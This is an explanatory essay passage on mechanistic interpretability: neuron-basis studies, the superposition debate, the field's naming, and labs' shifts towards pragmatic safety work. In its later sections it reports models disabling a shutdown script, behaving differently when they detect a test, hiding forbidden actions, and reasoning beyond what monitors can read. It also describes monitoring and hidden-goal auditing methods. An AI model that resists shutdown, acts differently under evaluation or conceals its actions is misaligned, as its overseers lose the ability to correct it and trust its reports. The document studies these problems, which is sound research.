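In November, Goodfire published more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many separate groups of MLP neurons. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations on each pass increased the model's loss by only 2.9%. The team then traced which earlier neurons activate a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect.

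Tigges and colleagues had AI agents describe each neuron's behaviour, and another model used the description to predict when the neuron would fire. It distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since knowing the general topic may be enough. In a harder test, the team removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description. This restored 73% of the lost performance that such a replacement could restore. The team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and their results are strongest for large activations.

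In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what each MLP neuron adds to the residual stream, which is always a multiple of the same vector. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the Gospel writer John, so it can look polysemantic if judged only by what makes it fire.

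Reading a neuron's output vector tests superposition more directly than listing the inputs that activate the neuron. If a neuron carried parts of two unrelated features, its output vector should contain parts of both. However, the study read the vectors with the J-lens, a technique for identifying the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers, and Anthropic acknowledged in October that noisy gradients corrupt the averages the J-lens uses. The count would also miss concepts that the lens cannot read.

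Shone and Dunlap found that facts are spread across many neurons, since they usually had to change many of them to make a model get a single fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally represented related concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

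### Objections to Cammarata's essay

The essay drew a lot of attention and some sharp criticism. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports three critics' objections. Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of leading models' internals and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but thought it changed little about the broader outlook for interpretability. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Nanda also objected that Cammarata stretched the word "readable" too far. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken the claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open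 question.

The November studies partly address Potts's objection because they include measurements that the essay lacked. Hilton's objection is harder to address because, even if every neuron had an accurate label, researchers would still have to explain how very large numbers of neurons work together.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Goodfire's sparsity test to 23 open models. The pseudonymous researchers allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss that Goodfire did and counted the neurons each model had to keep. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three model families without mixture-of-experts layers. These results are compatible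 with clean neurons, but they suggest that a complete explanation of even one token would be enormous.

inneratom-ai also questioned how far Goodfire's own figure applies. Goodfire had left one group of neurons, which is active for every token, out of its count. Including it raised the share of active neurons kept from about 8% to about 18%, although ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. The authors have not yet checked this in the model that Goodfire tested.

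Gorton found curve features in InceptionV1 that no single neuron represents, which is also awkward for Cammarata. Cammarata could reply that neighbouring curve neurons are closely related, so combining them is very different from spreading a car feature across neurons that mainly detect dogs. That would save the claim about arbitrary mixing, but researchers would still need to study combinations of neurons.

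### Where superposition might still occur

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In one, the features are perpendicular to each other but don't line up with the neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, in the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, yet there are only as many features as dimensions, and a rotation would separate them. Finding a polysemantic neuron therefore doesn't prove that a network has more features than dimensions, and neurons with clear meanings don't rule out superposition elsewhere in the network.

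Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that something like superposition probably occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the residual stream needs more compression and superposition everywhere would create too much noise. Correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Linsefors also cites Goodfire's work on splitting a model's weights into components, which found fewer active MLP components than there were neurons.

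Neurons and learned features may suit different parts of a transformer. The residual stream has no neurons, so researchers who want to interpret it must find directions in it another way. Neurons could still be the better unit for MLP layers, where each neuron applies its own non-linear function.

### Measurements that would separate the views

The quickest test would be in InceptionV1, where researchers could remove the car detector's contribution to the dog neurons and see whether later layers become worse at recognising cars. If Cammarata is right that later layers don't use the combination, removing it should do little harm beyond its effect on each dog neuron's ordinary function. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata also now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape common to both, whereas *Zoom In* had ruled out any shared feature. Testing the neuron on drawings of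 plain V shapes would help decide between these two accounts, much as drawings of curves helped test the curve detectors.

Raters should score neurons and learned features from the same layer of a language model by the same rules, without knowing which are which. The sample should include weak activations and, as a control, neurons and features from an untrained model. It should also include fake neurons, each made by combining the activating texts of two unrelated neurons. People can find a connection between most pairs of topics, and if raters often assigned these mixtures a single function, the 90% figure would mean very little. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test that figure.

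To compare neurons and learned features fairly, researchers also need a common measure, such as how many of each they must keep to preserve a model's predictions equally well, without letting error terms make up the difference. They could then use each description to predict the effect of changing the weights before making the change, a test Olah and colleagues proposed for circuits in 2020. Wrong predictions would count against either approach, even if its labels were neat.

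## How the field got its name, and whether full reverse-engineering serves AI safety

### The origin of the term

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in the Distill thread. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, explain that he wanted to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, then the main way of interpreting image networks. A saliency map highlights the pixels that most affect a network's answer. In a photograph of a car, it might highlight the wheels, but it would not show which neurons detect wheels or how later neurons combine wheels with windows. By 2020, several studies had also questioned how reliable these maps were.

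Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four senses that the term has since acquired:

1. The narrow technical sense covers research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, which turn its input into its output.
2. The broad technical sense covers any research on a model's internals, such as its weights or activations.
3. The narrow cultural sense covers any research by a particular community, which grew out of the Circuits work and the AI safety movement.
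4. The broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research, especially on language models.

Suppose a researcher finds that a model's activations differ between singular and plural nouns, but does not test whether the model uses the difference. The study is mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not in the narrow one. Whether it is mechanistic in the narrow cultural sense depends on who the researcher is. Some researchers favour an even stricter technical definition, which requires a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads alone would not meet it, because they do not explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern.

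### A separate culture

Circuit analysis was new in computer vision, but researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been looking inside neural networks since at least 2016. They had studied single neurons and attention heads, and had used probes, small classifiers trained to detect a given piece of information in a model's activations. Their BlackboxNLP workshop began in 2018, and the field's main conference gave interpretability its own track in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that explaining how pairs of heads work together, as in induction heads, went beyond earlier work on individual heads. But they argue that the circuits researchers' goals and methods mostly continued existing research within a separate culture.

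Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP, or outside machine learning, and joined the field because they thought language models might threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on forums such as LessWrong, in Discord and Slack groups, and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the AI safety community opposed publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. As a result, many NLP researchers did not know this other community existed, and those who did complained it was reinventing their tools.

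The separation harmed the research. By 2019, NLP researchers had found that some probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. In 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders. Researchers who knew the earlier result would have had reason to test autoencoders on random networks when they began using them.

Neel Nanda, a core contributor to the Framework paper, did much to spread the term and the culture. In 2022 he released TransformerLens, a software library for examining and altering a language model's activations, and published a popular guide to the field. The guide described mechanistic interpretability as something that "feels distinct", with its own culture and research taste, but gave no strict definition. Nanda has also supervised projects in MATS, a training program that has been a key route into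 interpretability since 2021.

Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that, as a result, the guide counted activation patching as mechanistic but classed the paper that Nanda credited with the technique as non-mechanistic. Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run of the model. They also note that researchers in the mechanistic community have returned to gradient-based attribution, the family of methods that the word "mechanistic" originally excluded.

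Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind have since defined mechanistic interpretability as using a model's internals to understand or explain its behaviour. They dislike narrower definitions, partly because so many people in the field already do broader work, and they consider it unimportant what their own research is called. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of inconsistency, but not to the complaint about neglected earlier work. Nanda has conceded that the community's efforts to engage with academic conferences did not extend to the specialist NLP venues.

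Saphra and Wiegreffe also warned in 2024 that AI safety researchers might abandon mechanistic interpretability and take some of its funding with them. They expected others to continue the work out of scientific curiosity. Within about a year, one of the field's largest teams had given up its original aim but was still working on interpretability.

### The case for full understanding

Olah's hopes that interpretability could help make AI safer predate the Distill thread. As Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, summarised them in 2019, researchers could audit a model for dangerous behaviour before using it and catch design mistakes early enough to fix them. They might even learn what a powerful model knows by studying its insides, without letting it act in the world. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described the team's work on superposition as laying a foundation for such goals,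 with the problem of scaling to large models still to be addressed.

Amodei wrote in his 2025 essay that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers could scan a model, retrain it to correct what they found, and scan it again, much as doctors check whether a treatment is working.

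Amodei's own forecast was less optimistic than this goal. He would "bet strongly" on reaching a sophisticated and reliable scan within five to ten years, but thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He therefore described a race between interpretability and advances in the models, and hoped that export controls on chips might give researchers an extra year or two. He also estimated that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, of which Anthropic had found only a small fraction.

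In December 2025, Leo Gao, who worked on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the goal of full reverse-engineering in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao (2025) argued that mechanistic understanding makes it much easier to work out what is happening inside a model, and that claims that the approach was dead were exaggerated. As evidence, he cited a series of increasingly simple and faithful circuits, including some from his own group.

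That group had taken up a hope from *Zoom In*, that someone might train a network without polysemantic neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything the model did not need for a given task. The remaining circuits often contained neurons for natural concepts, joined by a few interpretable connections.

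OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the project "a very ambitious bet" and says it has succeeded so far only on simple behaviours. The method requires training a new model, so it does not explain the dense models that companies already use. DeepMind's team saw no sign that inherently interpretable models would become efficient enough to compete with the strongest systems.

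### Why DeepMind's team changed course

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations for a given number of active features. The team found designs that did better on this measure, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would allow researchers to do.

In March 2025 the team published clearer results from practical tasks, including detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. On unfamiliar kinds of prompt, classifiers built from a few readable autoencoder features did worse than a linear probe trained directly on the model's activations. The team had expected them to do better, since they should rely less on accidental patterns in the training data. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing unwanted knowledge from models. They were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to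 look for, such as features that indicate whether a model recognises the person or place in a question. The team concluded that the method did not justify the effort the field was putting into it, and made it a lower priority.

The team announced a wider change on 1 December 2025, when *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) replaced complete reverse-engineering with "pragmatic interpretability" as the team's main goal. Under this approach, researchers should start each project from a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress towards it with a "proxy task" on current models. They should try simple methods first, including ones that do not look inside the model.

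One reason was disappointment with existing methods. Larger autoencoders kept finding concepts that smaller ones had left in their error terms, and the remaining error showed no sign of disappearing. Models often compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes such experiments hard to interpret. Models had also started to write long chains of reasoning and act over many steps, which existing methods handled badly. The other reason was that models now did things worth investigating, such as cheating on tasks or behaving differently during tests.

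The team's main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0% on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it detected that it was being tested and chose the most ethical action. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic built a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations, that represented awareness of being tested. Subtracting it while the model ran raised the rate to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not produce a better one.

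This example shows that work can be useful with little understanding, but also how it may go wrong. Subtracting the vector could have made the model behave worse for reasons unrelated to tests, for instance if the vector also contained concepts related to misbehaviour. Nanda and colleagues doubted this, but called it an important possibility to check. They also noted that several vectors stopped the model from talking about being tested without making it resort to blackmail. Researchers need to know more about what each intervention changes to decide which one shows how the model would behave in real use.

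In another case, the team did not need to examine the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, even when told to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers clarified that shutdown took priority over the problems, Gemini always complied. Some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same change, so confusion may not explain the behaviour in every model.

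Nanda had already lowered his hopes, and in an interview with Robert Wiblin he called the most ambitious version of the field probably dead. He saw no realistic way to understand enough of a model's complexity to give the robust guarantees that some people wanted. The 2025 post answers the question "Aren't you just giving up?" with "Maybe?", and adds that complete reverse-engineering was only ever a means to safe AI.

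### Can tasks crowd out understanding?

In the discussion below the post, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected to choosing research by its expected impact. He thought that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of theories they had not yet invented. Requiring their work to be useful within ten years, in his view, would have made matters worse. One reply was that the great majority of progress comes from incremental work. Nanda and colleagues accepted that undirected research might produce more of the largest breakthroughs, but thought that most interpretability researchers were already too drawn to it. They disagreed among themselves about how much of it to do.

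*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more specifically that research on a model's internals takes a lot of resources, and that under the pragmatic approach it must compete on the same task with methods that need fewer resources and ignore the internals. The projects that continue are then those that score well, whether or not they explain anything. The post's example is the natural language autoencoder, which it says fails as both explanation and monitoring.

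*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced this method at Anthropic. One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward descriptions that are faithful to the model's computation. The critic is therefore right to worry that a fluent description might be invented. A description also does not show which part of the activation prompted it.

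However, the claim that the method fails on practical tasks seems too strong. AI agents equipped with it outperformed baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. It also helped Anthropic find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

Tasks can also test understanding directly. Nanda and colleagues cite an exercise in which one group trained a hidden goal into a model and other researchers had to discover it. Amodei had described a similar exercise as early practice for his scan. But the investigators' training data included some obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated search of that data. A team could do well there and still miss a goal that a model had acquired in some other way.

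The pragmatic standard allows ambitious work, since correctly predicting the effect of an intervention counts as success. How long to wait is a harder question. The team recommends limiting the time spent on exploration, aims for two weeks itself, and advises against more than one extension if no suitable task emerges. Cammarata and colleagues spent months on curve detectors before they could write the weights of a working circuit by hand, and under such a rule they might have had to stop.

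### Anthropic's new priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's team also announced a change in priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described its long-term agenda as fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components and explaining how these interact, which is close to what the Distill team had set out to do with InceptionV1. Over the previous year, Anthropic's team had shifted towards work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words, and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

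The new priorities respond to problems with current models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigating such incidents often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" at the time.

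These developments weaken part of DeepMind's argument from a year earlier. Nanda's team had found it remarkably convenient to read a model's written reasoning, which was enough to explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, reading what they write will explain less, and researchers will have to look inside the model more often. They could still do that without trying to understand the whole model.

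Anthropic's team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise from training. A recent example is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages Jacobians over many positions in text to produce one linear map for each layer, which turns the layer's activations into a list of words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used it to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, even if it never does. They argue that models use these concepts for flexible reasoning, and that much more automatic processing happens beneath them.

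Noisy gradients spoil this average, so in October Anthropic introduced a version that groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. This version recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

This kind of basic science differs from circuit analysis. An attribution graph is meant to show how a model gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The J-lens might reveal that the model is representing "Texas", which could be enough for monitoring, but it doesn't explain how that representation arose. It is also designed to find content that a model could put into words, so it may miss harmful processing that never takes that form.

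### Where the sides disagree

Nanda's team and Gao differ most clearly on whether full understanding is feasible. Nanda and colleagues think networks have some legible structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. They believe interpretability has succeeded in explaining the structure but has made little progress on the heuristics. Gao expects circuits to keep getting simpler and more faithful. Cammarata has become more optimistic since concluding that most neurons are already readable.

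Some of this disagreement is about what "full" means. A commenter on Gao's essay argued that no person could hold a complete explanation in their head, because the world is very detailed and AI systems inherit much of that detail. A more modest goal would be that a person could answer any particular question about a model, given enough time. Clean neurons or sparse circuits would help with that even if nobody read the whole explanation.

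Views on when AGI, or AI with general human-level abilities, will arrive also matter, but to a limited extent. Nanda's team gives special weight to the possibility that it will arrive in two to five years, because work that becomes useful only later would then be too late. But the team says it would want regular practical tests even if AGI were 20 years away, since it thinks research without them goes astray. Ngo would presumably object to those tests no matter when AGI was expected.

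Whether partial understanding is enough depends on the task. Investigators who find a hidden goal have succeeded, even if they understand little else about the model. If they find nothing, they can declare the model safe only if their methods would probably have found such a goal, so the parts they do not understand matter more. Nanda does not expect interpretability to provide that kind of guarantee and wants to combine it with other safety methods. Amodei's scan could be imperfect as long as it missed few serious problems, but researchers do not yet know how much of a model they must understand to build such a scan.
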